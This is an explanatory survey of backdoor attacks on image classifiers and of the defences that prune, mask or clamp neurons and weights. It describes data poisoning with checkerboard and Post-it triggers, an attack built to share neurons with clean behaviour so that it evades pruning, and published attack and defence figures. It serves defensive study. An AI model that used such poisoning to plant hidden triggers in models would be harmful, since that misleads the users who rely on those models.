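# Pruning and clamping defences against neural-network backdoors, compared with penalties on outlier weights

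## Backdoors and the ways to edit them out of a network

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker trains or writes into a neural network. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. The usual backdoor makes the classifier return a label the attacker chose whenever the trigger is in the picture, whatever else the picture shows.

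Some defences edit the trained network, either by removing parts of it (pruning) or by limiting how large its internal values can get (clamping). Another approach adds a penalty during training to stop suspicious values from forming. Both depend on some idea of what a backdoor looks like inside the network.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered slightly so that a clean network misclassifies them. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, describes two differences. A single backdoor trigger works on pictures of almost anything, whereas an adversarial alteration made for one image fails on others. An attacker also has to insert a backdoor into the network before using it, but an adversarial attack requires no change to the network.

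### How a backdoor gets in

Training a large network is expensive, so people often get someone else to do it. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) examines how a dishonest supplier could exploit this. A user might send a trainer the network's design and the training images and get back the trained network, or she might download a trained network from an online repository and adapt it to her own task. In both cases she tests the network on images she has held back and accepts it if it is accurate enough. The supplier can do anything that passes this test, including adding images to the training set, changing the training settings, and setting numbers in the network by hand.

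Someone who trains her own network can still end up with a backdoor if she uses pictures from an untrusted source. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, lists poisoned data, malicious code and direct changes to the model's weights as the ways to insert a backdoor.

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) did this with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 5,000 training images in each. They took 5% of the images from every class except "plane", stamped a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard in the bottom right corner, and relabelled them as planes. On the full training set, that comes to 2,250 mislabelled images. They then trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, for 200 passes through the data. The training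 procedure doesn't distinguish false labels from correct ones, so the network learns to associate the checkerboard with planes while it learns the ordinary classes.

The finished network classified 99.97% of the stamped test images as planes and 93.73% of ordinary images correctly. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of attacks and defences, reports 93.65% for a closely related network trained on clean CIFAR-10, so a user who tested only ordinary images would see nothing wrong.

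Physical objects can also trigger a backdoor. Gu and colleagues trained a backdoored detector of US traffic signs, using a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note as the trigger. It classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for a detector without the backdoor. When they photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it stuck on it, the backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

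Wu and Wang reproduced some attacks whose triggers are not fixed patches. One blends a pattern of random noise into the whole picture at 20% strength, and another generates a different trigger for every image. In clean-label attacks, the attacker stamps only pictures that already belong to the target class, so someone checking the labels finds no mistakes.

### Weights, neurons and activations

A network is a stack of layers, and each layer consists of neurons. A neuron takes in the numbers that the layer below puts out and produces one number of its own. In Wu and Wang's notation, the output of neuron $k$ in layer $l$ is

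$$h_k^{(l)} = \sigma\left(\mathbf{w}_k^{(l)\top}\,\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)} + b_k^{(l)}\right)$$

where $\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)}$ is the list of outputs from the previous layer (for the first layer, the pixels). The list $\mathbf{w}_k^{(l)}$ holds the neuron's weights, one for each incoming number. The neuron multiplies every input by its weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant $b_k^{(l)}$, the bias. Then comes $\sigma$, a simple nonlinear function. The commonest is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result, $h_k^{(l)}$, is the neuron's activation. Weights and biases stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every picture. The last layer gives a score for each label, and the highest score wins.

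Image networks mostly use convolutional layers, which apply small sets of weights, called filters, at every position in the picture. The outputs of one filter form a channel. Strictly, each position in a channel is a neuron, but papers on pruning tend to count the whole channel as one. In *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), for example, pruning a neuron means removing one output channel from a layer. Counting this way, Wu and Wang give a ResNet-18 4,810 neurons and about 11 million parameters, so deciding which neurons to keep is a far smaller problem than deciding which weights to keep.

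Gu and colleagues looked for the backdoor inside two networks. In a classifier of handwritten digits, they found first-layer filters that seemed to detect only the trigger. The traffic-sign network had no such filters, but three groups of neurons in its last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was in the picture.

They then used those three groups of neurons to make the attack stronger. In their experiment, the attacker multiplies the weights going into these neurons by a factor $k$, and a user then downloads the US network and retrains its final layers on Swedish signs. The Swedish network got 61.6% of triggered signs right with $k = 1$, 45.1% with $k = 20$, and 30.8% with $k = 100$. Accuracy on clean signs also fell, but more slowly, from 74.9% to 68.3% and then 59.4%.

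Later defences rely on two pictures of a backdoor: a few neurons that do little else, and a few unusually large weights. Both had appeared by 2017. However, the attacker had created the large weights deliberately. Ordinary poisoning may not produce them, which would be a problem for defences that target such weights.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

Defenders want a low attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. They also want to maintain high clean accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on inputs without a trigger.

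Wu and Wang exclude test pictures of planes when they compute the attack success rate, because a network without a backdoor would also classify them as planes. With ten classes of equal size, including them would give such a network an attack success rate of about 10%. When the attacker will accept any wrong answer, Liu and colleagues instead use $1 - A_{\text{backdoor}}/A_{\text{clean}}$, where $A_{\text{backdoor}}$ is the accuracy on triggered inputs and $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the accuracy on clean ones.

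Neither attack success rate nor clean accuracy is very informative alone. A network that labels every image "frog" has an attack success rate of zero if the attacker's target label was "plane", but its clean accuracy is poor. Yet Abad and colleagues found that about 65% of the defences at AI conferences and 80% of those at security conferences were published with an attack success rate, but only about 48% and 39% with a clean accuracy. In their own tests on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, several defences left clean accuracy close to zero.

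A repaired network can have high clean accuracy and a low attack success rate but still misclassify pictures that carry the trigger. For example, it may no longer label a ship with the trigger as a plane, but label it as a truck instead. In BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues therefore also measure robust accuracy, the share of triggered pictures that get their correct label. They found that repaired networks recovered the correct label less often on datasets with more classes, as one would expect when there are more possible wrong labels.

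### What the defender has to work with

Some defences need only the trained model. Channel Lipschitzness pruning, for example, identifies suspicious neurons from their weights without running any images through the network. More commonly, the defender also has defence data, a small set of trusted clean examples. In Wu and Wang's main experiments this was 500 images, or 1% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Such a defender often can't retrain from scratch because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a user may have the infected model and some validation data but not the original training set.

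Even a little clean data can be hard to get. In federated learning, many clients train one model together without showing their data to each other or to the server that combines their updates. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) had to ask the clients which neurons their data activated, knowing that some of the clients might be the attackers.

A defender has the most power when they control training. They have a dataset that may contain poisoned examples, and they decide how the network learns from it. Abad and colleagues found that nearly 60% of published defences work after training and 33% during it, and they think the field relies too heavily on repairing trained networks.

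Someone who has downloaded a finished network can prune it immediately, but a penalty on outlier weights helps them only if they train the network further. A malicious trainer would have had no reason to apply one during the original training.

### Six operations

As an invented example, a neuron has weights 0.2, −0.1, 0.3 and 4.0, no bias, and a ReLU. Its first three inputs equal 1 on every picture. The fourth comes from a neuron that detects the checkerboard trigger, and equals 2 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The output is 0.4 on a clean picture and 8.4 on a triggered one. If this neuron feeds the score for "plane", the network will probably classify the triggered picture as a plane. A defender could do any of the following.

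- Remove the neuron, which is what pruning usually means in this literature. All its weights become zero, so its output no longer depends on the picture. Wu and Wang keep the bias, to spare clean accuracy.
- Mask the neuron, which multiplies its weights by a number between 0 and 1. An algorithm can adjust such a number gradually, and at the end a threshold turns small masks into 0 (the neuron goes) and the rest into 1 (it stays).
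- Zero the extreme weight. This cuts one connection and leaves the rest of the neuron as it was.
- Clip the weight, or clamp it, which means moving a value that lies outside a fixed range to the nearest limit of the range.
- Cap the activation. The neuron keeps all its weights, but its output can't rise above a set limit.
- Add a penalty, also called a regulariser, to the training loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. Weights far from what is typical of their layer then cost something, although nothing forbids them.

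| Operation | Output, clean picture | Output, checkerboard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 8.4 |
| Remove the neuron | 0 | 0 |
| Mask of 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Zero the weight of 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Clip weights to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Cap the activation at 1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Penalise outlier weights in training | depends on training | depends on training |

Everything in this list except the penalty edits the model or limits its values directly. If the defender clips a weight to 0.5, it stays at 0.5 regardless of the effect on the rest of the network. The penalty changes what training finds, because training minimises $\mathcal{L} + \lambda R$ instead of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ on the data alone. Here $R$ grows with the outlier weights and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A large weight can survive if it lowers the loss on the data by more than it raises $\lambda R$. However,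 the remaining weights can adjust to the penalty throughout training, which they can't do when someone edits the network afterwards.

The literature uses "pruning" and "clamping" more loosely than this. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, contrast their penalty on outlier weights with pruning methods, which they say "typically clamp weights". But pruning sets a value to zero, while clamping sets it to a limit, and in the table this is the difference between 0.4 and 1.4. They designed the penalty for a different fault, catastrophic overfitting, in which a network trained to withstand one kind of adversarial attack that takes little compute loses its resistance to all the others. They argue that this fault works much as a backdoor does.

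The invented neuron makes some of these operations look more effective than they are, because its whole backdoor runs through one weight. Suppose the checkerboard signal arrived through twenty weights of 0.2, each with an input of 2. The output on a triggered picture would still be 8.4, but no weight would stand out, so zeroing, clipping and a penalty on outliers would have no effect. Removing the neuron or capping its activation would still work.

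Each operation assumes that a backdoor takes a particular form inside the network, and both that assumption and what happens to the attack success rate and clean accuracy when it is wrong matter. Removing neurons works best if the backdoor has its own neurons, such as ones that stay dormant on clean pictures. Liu and colleagues built an attack that deliberately puts clean and backdoor behaviour into the same neurons. Wu and colleagues encountered the problem in the federated setting with attacks that weren't designed to cause it. Pruning fully removed a backdoor that turned the digit 9 into a 1 but failed on one that turned 9 into a 5, which they attributed to shared neurons. An activation cap needs the trigger to push some activation higher than clean pictures do. Weight limits and the penalty need the backdoor to depend on extreme weights, and Zhao and colleagues report that their penalty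 had no effect where training produced no outlier weights.

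## Fine-Pruning: removing neurons that stay silent on clean data

In 2017, Gu and colleagues suggested that a user could inspect the parts of a network that never activate during validation, because they had found neurons in their traffic-sign network that responded only to the trigger. A year later, Liu and colleagues turned this into Fine-Pruning, a defence that removes neurons that stay silent on clean images, without inspecting them. Abad and colleagues count Fine-Pruning as one of the first two backdoor defences, and it is the third most common baseline for newer ones.

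Fine-Pruning relies on networks having spare capacity. A backdoored network does its ordinary task about as well as a clean network of the same size, even though it has also learned the attacker's task, so the ordinary task can't have needed the whole network. Engineers already knew this from pruning networks to reduce computation, which can remove a large share of the neurons with little loss of accuracy. Liu and colleagues also claimed that the backdoor sits in the neurons the ordinary task doesn't need. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored face recogniser and a backdoored speech recogniser, they found neurons that were quiet on clean inputs and active on triggered ones.

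Spare capacity shows only that a backdoor could have neurons to itself. It doesn't show that every backdoor will.

### The pruning algorithm

The defender needs the trained network and some clean validation data, and does the following.

1. Run the clean data through the network and record the mean activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Remove the neuron with the lowest mean.
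3. Measure accuracy on the validation data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until accuracy falls below a limit chosen in advance.

Liu and colleagues prune only the last convolutional layer because later layers represent features more sparsely, so removing a neuron there has a larger effect on the network's behaviour. Pruning takes little compute because it requires running the network but not training it.

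A neuron with a low mean activation on clean data may still fire strongly on a few inputs. Only a mean of exactly zero implies that a ReLU neuron stayed silent on every clean input, because ReLU outputs can't be negative. For example, a neuron that outputs 4 on one of 43 equally common classes and 0 on the rest has a mean of about 0.09. The defence would remove it early, even though that one class may depend on it. This might partly explain why Wang and colleagues saw accuracy drop rapidly when they applied Fine-Pruning to a classifier of 43 German traffic signs, although they don't give a cause.

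According to Liu and colleagues, pruning goes through roughly three phases. The defence first removes neurons that respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, which changes neither clean accuracy nor the attack success rate. It then removes neurons that respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so the attack success rate falls while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it starts removing neurons that respond to clean inputs, and pruning stops when clean accuracy drops.

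The ranking doesn't guarantee this order, because neurons that respond to nothing and neurons that respond only to the trigger both have a mean activation near zero on clean data. The backdoor neurons tend to be pruned later, presumably because they respond faintly to some clean inputs.

The defender can't see the first two phases. She has no triggered inputs with which to measure the attack success rate, and clean accuracy is about the same just before the backdoor fails as just after. She can observe only the final drop in accuracy, so she has to prune until it occurs and hope that the backdoor neurons are gone by then. If she allows too small a drop, she may stop before removing them, and if she allows too large a drop, she loses accuracy unnecessarily.

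### Faces, spoken digits and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the defence on three attacks from earlier work.

The first attack was on a face recogniser with the DeepID design, a small convolutional network. The dataset had 100 images of each of 1,283 people, taken from a collection of YouTube faces, and 90% of the images were used for training. The trigger was a particular pair of sunglasses, which the attacker added to the faces of 180 randomly chosen people, relabelling those people as the target. The resulting network was 97.8% accurate on clean images.

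The speech recogniser used AlexNet, an image network, to identify spoken digits. Its training set had 3,000 clean recordings and 300 more with a noise pattern as the trigger. Each of these 300 was labelled as the digit after the one spoken, with 9 becoming 0. Accuracy on clean recordings was 99%, and the attack succeeded 77% of the time, less often than in the other two networks.

Fine-Pruning's traffic-sign experiment used the same kind of detector as Gu and colleagues, with a Post-it note as the trigger. The attack added a triggered copy of every training image, each with a random wrong label. The attacker accepts any wrong answer, so the attack success rate is the relative fall in accuracy when the trigger is present.

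In all three networks, the attack success rate stayed high until the defender had removed between 68% and 82% of the neurons in the layer. It then fell sharply, while clean accuracy was still close to its original level. When pruning stopped at a 4% drop in clean accuracy, the attack success rate had fallen from 99% to 0% for faces, from 77% to 13% for speech, and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs.

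Liu and colleagues call the pruned networks "immune to backdoor attacks". That claim is fair for the face recogniser but not for the other two networks. The 35% figure for traffic signs does overstate the backdoor's effect, because a Post-it can cause mistakes without any backdoor. In earlier experiments by Gu and colleagues, a clean detector correctly classified 90.0% of ordinary signs and 82.0% of signs with a yellow square. By the relative measure, that drop is an attack success rate of about 9% on a network nobody had attacked, which still leaves most of the 35% unexplained.

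### When clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons

Pruning alone did little against the attack that Liu and colleagues designed to evade it, in which clean and backdoor behaviour share neurons. In the face recogniser, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the attack success rate dropped. In the speech recogniser, reducing the attack success rate to 13% lowered clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the earlier attack. In the traffic-sign detector, clean accuracy fell and the attack success rate stayed high.

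So some backdoors use neurons that stay dormant on clean data, but a backdoor can also work without them. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit, so the same neuron can respond moderately to clean inputs and very strongly to triggered ones, and its mean on clean data will look ordinary. A backdoor could also work by suppressing neurons that clean inputs normally activate. Wu, Zhu and colleagues concluded from their federated-learning tests that clean and triggered inputs can rely on the same neurons even without an attacker deliberately causing it.

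### Adding fine-tuning

The full defence, Fine-Pruning, prunes the network and then fine-tunes it on clean data. To see why both steps might be necessary, consider how training changes the weights of neuron $k$ in layer $l$. If $z_k^{(l)}$ is the neuron's weighted sum before the ReLU, the gradient of the loss for one input is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \mathbf{w}_k^{(l)}} = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_k^{(l)}}\;\sigma'\!\left(z_k^{(l)}\right)\;\mathbf{h}^{(l-1)}$$

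When $z_k^{(l)}$ is negative, the ReLU is flat, so $\sigma'$ and the whole gradient are zero. Fine-tuning on clean data therefore doesn't change the weights of a neuron that is silent on every clean input, however long it runs. A penalty on the weights could still change them, because its gradient depends only on the weights. If clean inputs activate the neuron, its gradient is generally not zero and fine-tuning can change it.

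Pruning can remove a backdoor that has its own neurons, and fine-tuning can rewrite the neurons that a backdoor shares with clean behaviour, so it is hard for the attacker to evade both. Fine-tuning also restores some of the accuracy lost to pruning.

The table gives the attack success rates that Liu and colleagues report. The first column doesn't exactly match the figures above because their starting rates for this experiment differ slightly from those for the pruning experiment.

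| Network and attack | No defence | Pruning only | Fine-tuning only | Fine-Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, ordinary | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Faces, shared neurons | 99.8% | – | 0% | 0% |
| Speech, shared neurons | 78% | – | 52% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, shared neurons | 89.9% | – | 41.9% | 36.6% |

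Fine-Pruning never reduced clean accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points, and it raised the accuracy of the ordinary traffic-sign network from 84.9% to 87.3%. For signs with a Post-it trigger, the 28.8% in the table means that this network classified about 62% correctly, up from less than 1% before Fine-Pruning, but still misread more than a third.

The results for faces don't fit the explanation very well. If the backdoor neurons are silent on clean faces, fine-tuning alone shouldn't be able to change them, yet it removed the backdoor completely. Perhaps the neurons weren't entirely silent, or changes elsewhere in the network were enough to outweigh their effect. Wang and colleagues used the same network design and the same number of people from YouTube videos, but fine-tuning on clean images only lowered their attack's success rate from 97.2% to 95.1%. Their trigger was a white square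 instead of sunglasses, and they fine-tuned for one pass over a tenth of the training data, while Liu and colleagues trained until the network stopped improving. Any of these differences could matter, so it's hard to predict whether fine-tuning alone will work.

Liu and colleagues also write that fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning work equally well when a backdoor shares neurons with clean inputs. Their speech results contradict this, because the attack still succeeded 52% of the time after fine-tuning but 0% of the time after Fine-Pruning.

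The Fine-Pruning paper compares defences by the defender's score, which is clean accuracy minus attack success rate. For speech, fine-tuning scores 0.555 against the ordinary attack and 0.468 against the shared-neuron attack, while Fine-Pruning scores 0.968 and 0.986. Fine-Pruning is therefore the better choice against either attack. However, neither attack was designed to survive pruning and fine-tuning together, so the result may not hold for one that was.

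"Fine-Pruning" acknowledges that fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker supplied and moves them towards a nearby solution that does well on clean data. One such solution may still contain the backdoor, and a non-zero gradient doesn't ensure that fine-tuning will avoid it. The paper proposes adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, since it would amount to training from scratch, but the paper doesn't establish how much is enough. It also tests only convolutional networks with ReLU activations.

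Fine-tuning takes longer than pruning but much less time than training from scratch. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet in under an hour, whereas full training can take more than six days.

Later researchers have mostly used Fine-Pruning as a defence to outperform, as Wu and Wang did when they introduced Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The procedure has changed little. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) applies it to an adapter, a small module attached to a model that takes both images and text. The defender ranks the adapter's neurons by mean activation and tries pruning between 10% and 95% of them. She chooses the largest share that leaves performance on clean data no more than 2.5% below the baseline, then fine-tunes on 1,000 clean samples. As in 2018, the defender uses only clean performance to decide how much to prune.

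### Pruning with a reconstructed trigger

The stopping problem would mostly disappear if the defender had the trigger, because she could watch the attack success rate fall. *Neural Cleanse*, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019, tries to reconstruct it from the network. For each label $y_t$, the defender searches for a small change to the picture that makes the network give that label to everything:

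$$\min_{m,\,\Delta}\;\; \ell\big(y_t,\; f((1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot \Delta)\big) + \lambda\,|m|$$

Here $x$ ranges over clean images, $f$ is the network, and $\ell$ is the classification loss. $\Delta$ is a pattern of colours, and $m$ sets how far the pattern replaces each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The term $\lambda|m|$ keeps the altered area small. A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to its target label, so the pattern for that label should be much smaller than the others. If one pattern is much smaller, the defender treats it as the reconstructed trigger.

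She then runs clean images through the network with and without this trigger and ranks neurons by how much more active the trigger makes them. She removes neurons from the top of the ranking until the network no longer responds to the reconstructed trigger. Because the ranking is based on response to the trigger, rather than on low activity on clean data as in Fine-Pruning, it can identify neurons that are also active on clean images, although removing them may still hurt clean accuracy.

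Wang and colleagues first pruned the second-to-last layer. On German traffic signs, removing 30% of its neurons reduced the attack success rate to nearly 0% and lowered clean accuracy by 5.06 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to sustain the attack, so the need to remove 30% suggests that the network had many redundant routes to the target label. On YouTube faces, clean accuracy fell much further, from 97.55% to 81.4%, because the layer has only 160 neurons and clean and backdoor behaviour were heavily mixed in them.

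Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better. In all four networks backdoored through poisoned data, the attack success rate fell below 1%, clean accuracy fell by less than 0.8%, and the defender removed at most 8% of the neurons. Liu and colleagues had to remove at least 68% of that layer. The triggers and most of the networks were different, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it suggests that most of the neurons Fine-Pruning removes are unrelated to the backdoor.

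The extra information takes a long time to compute. Reconstruction took 14.6 seconds per label on one graphics card, or 5.2 hours for the 1,283 labels of the face recogniser. Wang and colleagues cut the total to 1.3 hours by stopping early on unpromising labels. For the most complicated networks they tested, a full search could take up to 17 days. The pruning itself adds little time.

The reconstruction also has to be accurate. Wang and colleagues tested two face recognisers with backdoors from Trojan Attack, which designs the trigger around particular neurons. After they pruned 30% of the neurons in one of them, the reconstructed trigger worked only 10.1% of the time, but the real one still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender testing only the reconstructed trigger would have thought the repair had nearly succeeded. When they compared the 1% of neurons that mattered most for each trigger,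 the overlap was only 10% to 12% in these two networks, compared with 58% to 89% in the four networks trained on poisoned data.

The reconstructed trigger, though imperfect, was more useful for fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues stamped it on a fifth of their fine-tuning images, kept the correct labels, and trained for one pass. The real trigger's success rate then fell to 3.7% in one Trojan Attack network and 0% in the other, and was at most 6.7% in the four networks trained on poisoned data.

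## Adversarial Neuron Pruning: finding sensitive neurons with learned masks

In Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), Wu and Wang find the small changes to neurons that most harm the network's performance on clean images, then remove the neurons most sensitive to those changes. The defender needs a few clean images but no trigger, and doesn't fine-tune the network afterwards. By contrast, Fine-Pruning ranks neurons by how active they are on clean images, and Neural Cleanse ranks them by how they respond to a reconstructed trigger.

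### Perturbing neurons instead of pictures

Adversarial examples alter the picture to cause a mistake, whereas Wu and Wang alter the neurons. They multiply a neuron's weights by $1+\delta$ and its bias by $1+\xi$. If its weighted inputs add up to $s$ and its bias is $b$, its output changes from $\sigma(s+b)$ to

$$\sigma\big((1+\delta)\,s + (1+\xi)\,b\big)$$

Every neuron has its own $\delta$ and $\xi$, each between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget. With a budget of 0.4, no weight or bias changes by more than 40%. An optimiser then searches for the values of $\delta$ and $\xi$ that most increase the classification loss on clean images.

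Wu and Wang tried this on three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. One was clean, one had a BadNets backdoor with a fixed trigger, and one had an input-aware backdoor, whose trigger differs from image to image. For the same budget, the backdoored networks made more mistakes than the clean one. They assigned most of the images they got wrong to the attacker's target class, even though none contained a trigger, while the clean network's mistakes went to other classes.

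The sensitivity seems to come from the backdoor itself rather than from the class imbalance that poisoning can create. The BadNets attack leaves 7,250 training images labelled "plane" and 4,750 in each other class, which might bias a network towards "plane" when its neurons are perturbed. To test this, Wu and Wang replaced the mislabelled images with genuine pictures of planes and trained another clean network. Its error rate was close to that of the first clean network. A backdoor from a clean-label attack, which keeps the classes balanced, still made a network more sensitive.

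The paper explains this sensitivity through the dormant neurons that Fine-Pruning also relies on. A suitable perturbation can raise a dormant neuron's output on a clean image until the neuron responds as if the trigger were present.

This works better for some dormant neurons than for others, so dormancy alone doesn't guarantee sensitivity. Suppose that on a clean picture a neuron's weighted inputs add up to −3 and its bias is 2.5. The total is −0.5, so the ReLU outputs 0. With a budget of 0.4, the optimiser can multiply the weights and the bias by anything from 0.6 to 1.4. It can therefore change the weighted sum to −1.8 and the bias to 3.5, and the neuron then outputs 1.7. But if the bias is −0.5, no multipliers in that range make the total positive. The neuron still outputs 0 unless perturbations in earlier layers change its inputs, which may well happen because the optimiser perturbs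 all the neurons at once.

### The objective

Wu and Wang give each neuron a mask between 0 and 1, and choose the masks by solving

$$\min_{\mathbf{m}\in[0,1]^n}\Big[\alpha\,L(\mathbf{m},\,\mathbf{1}) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_i|,\,|\xi_i|\le\epsilon} L(\mathbf{m}+\boldsymbol{\delta},\,\mathbf{1}+\boldsymbol{\xi})\Big]$$

Here $n$ is the number of neurons, $\mathbf{m}$ is the list of their masks, and $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ are the lists of their perturbations. $L(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v})$ is the classification loss on the defence data after multiplying each neuron's weights by its entry in $\mathbf{u}$ and its bias by its entry in $\mathbf{v}$. The list of ones, $\mathbf{1}$, leaves the biases unchanged. The first term is the loss of the masked network, and the second is its loss under the worst perturbation within the budget. Wu and Wang set the balance between them with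 $\alpha = 0.2$, so the perturbed loss counts four times as much as the unperturbed one.

If a backdoor neuron matters little for classifying clean images, lowering its mask barely affects the first term but reduces the second, because the perturbation can no longer make the neuron as strong. With $\epsilon = 0.4$, the largest possible multiplier on its weights falls from 1.4 at a mask of 1 to 0.4 at a mask of 0. Lowering the mask of a neuron that is needed for clean images raises the first term, which tends to keep that mask up.

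### The algorithm

Solving the inner maximisation properly for every change in the masks would take too long, so the algorithm alternates between the two problems.

1. Set all the masks to 1.
2. Take a batch of 128 clean images and draw random starting values of $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.
3. Move each of these values by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, then clip it to the range from $-\epsilon$ to $\epsilon$.
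4. Move the masks one gradient step in the direction that lowers the whole objective, then clip them to [0, 1].
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for 2,000 iterations.
6. Remove every neuron whose mask is below 0.2, and set the other masks to 1.

ANP clamps the masks and the perturbations, but never the weights. If a neuron isn't pruned, a weight of 4.0 in it is still 4.0 at the end, so ANP removes an outlier weight only by pruning its whole neuron.

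The last step also restores surviving neurons to their original weights, so a neuron with a mask of 0.25 goes from a quarter strength back to full strength. The repaired network therefore differs from the one the optimiser found, and the defence relies on most masks being either close to 0 or clearly above the threshold.

The procedure needs one change for most modern image networks because they use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each channel to a standard mean and spread, then multiplies them by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. If a perturbation multiplies a neuron's weights and bias by 1.4, its weighted sum also grows by a factor of 1.4, and the normalisation cancels this. Wu and Wang therefore perturb the learned scale and shift instead, and move the masks to the batch-normalisation step too. A pruned channel then outputs the same value for every image, and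 that value depends on the channel's shift.

### Six attacks on CIFAR-10

The main experiment uses ResNet-18 and 500 clean images, with the same settings for all six attacks. BadNets uses a fixed checkerboard trigger, and Blend uses a fixed noise pattern. Two are versions of the input-aware attack, one with a single target class and one that makes the model label each class as the next. The last two are clean-label attacks, one with checkerboards in the corners and one with a wave pattern over the whole image. The table gives averages over five runs and includes Wu and Wang's own test of Fine-Pruning.

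| Attack | Clean accuracy before | After Fine-Pruning | After ANP | Attack success before | After Fine-Pruning | After ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.73% | 92.18% | 90.20% | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% |
| Blend | 94.82% | 92.40% | 93.44% | 100.0% | 65.39% | 0.46% |
| Input-aware, one target | 93.89% | 91.57% | 92.62% | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% |
| Input-aware, all classes | 94.10% | 92.28% | 92.79% | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% |
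| Clean-label, checkerboards | 93.78% | 91.91% | 92.67% | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% |
| Clean-label, wave | 93.64% | 91.64% | 93.40% | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% |

ANP brought the attack success rate below 1% for five of the six attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 points on average. The largest drop was 3.53 points, on the BadNets network, where Fine-Pruning lost less. Fine-tuning alone, at the higher of two learning rates, reduced attack success nearly as much as ANP but lowered accuracy by 7.04 points.

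The small amount of clean data contributed heavily to Fine-Pruning's worst result, 65.39% on Blend. When Wu and Wang gave it 5,000 clean images, it reduced Blend to 0.38%, compared with 2.13% for ANP. It also beat ANP on BadNets and on the clean-label checkerboards. However, its clean accuracy was lower, between 85% and 89%, compared with at least 93% for ANP.

With only 50 images, ANP's attack success rate was below 3% for every attack except Blend. Blend averaged 5.70%, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points across runs, although Wu and Wang write that the rate always stayed below 5%. Clean accuracy fell to between 85% and 90%. With Fine-Pruning, Blend's success rate was still 99.95%. Wu and Wang attribute ANP's modest need for data to the small number of masks.

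ANP took 241.5 seconds with 500 images, compared with 93.8 for fine-tuning and 1,427.1 for Fine-Pruning. ANP is slower than fine-tuning because every iteration needs an extra backward pass to find the perturbation. Fine-Pruning's time is surprising because pruning itself involves no training. All three methods trained for 2,000 iterations, so Fine-Pruning must have spent most of its time on the pruning stage, perhaps remeasuring accuracy after each removal.

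A defender short of time could stop ANP early. On the BadNets network, removing the 4% of neurons with the smallest mask values after 20 iterations cut attack success to 6.28%, with 86.65% clean accuracy. Results after 100 iterations were about as good as after 2,000.

Wu and Wang also trained the masks without any perturbation ($\alpha = 1$). Removing just over 5% of the neurons, lowest mask values first, still disabled the backdoor, but clean accuracy started to fall sharply at about the same point. So training the masks on clean accuracy alone gives low values to backdoor neurons but also to neurons that the ordinary task needs, and adding the perturbation separates the two groups.

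ANP prunes neurons in all layers, whereas Fine-Pruning considers only the last convolutional layer, and this difference may matter a great deal. In a small network for handwritten digits, Wu and Wang pruned two neurons from the convolutional layers, which cut attack success from 99.99% to 0.43% with clean accuracy at 99.04%. When they instead pruned 150 neurons from only the fully connected layer that follows, attack success was 4.42% and clean accuracy was 92.48%. They suspect that the neurons for a simple trigger are mostly in early layers, although one small network is weak evidence for that.

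### Perturbation size and number of steps

The algorithm takes a single step towards the worst perturbation. More steps should get closer to the true maximum in the objective, which might improve the defence. Wu and Wang tested this on the Blend attack with 500 images.

| Steps | Neurons removed, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Attack success, $\epsilon=0.1$ | Neurons removed, $\epsilon=0.4$ | Attack success, $\epsilon=0.4$ |
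|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 159 | 65.19% | 233 | 0.46% |
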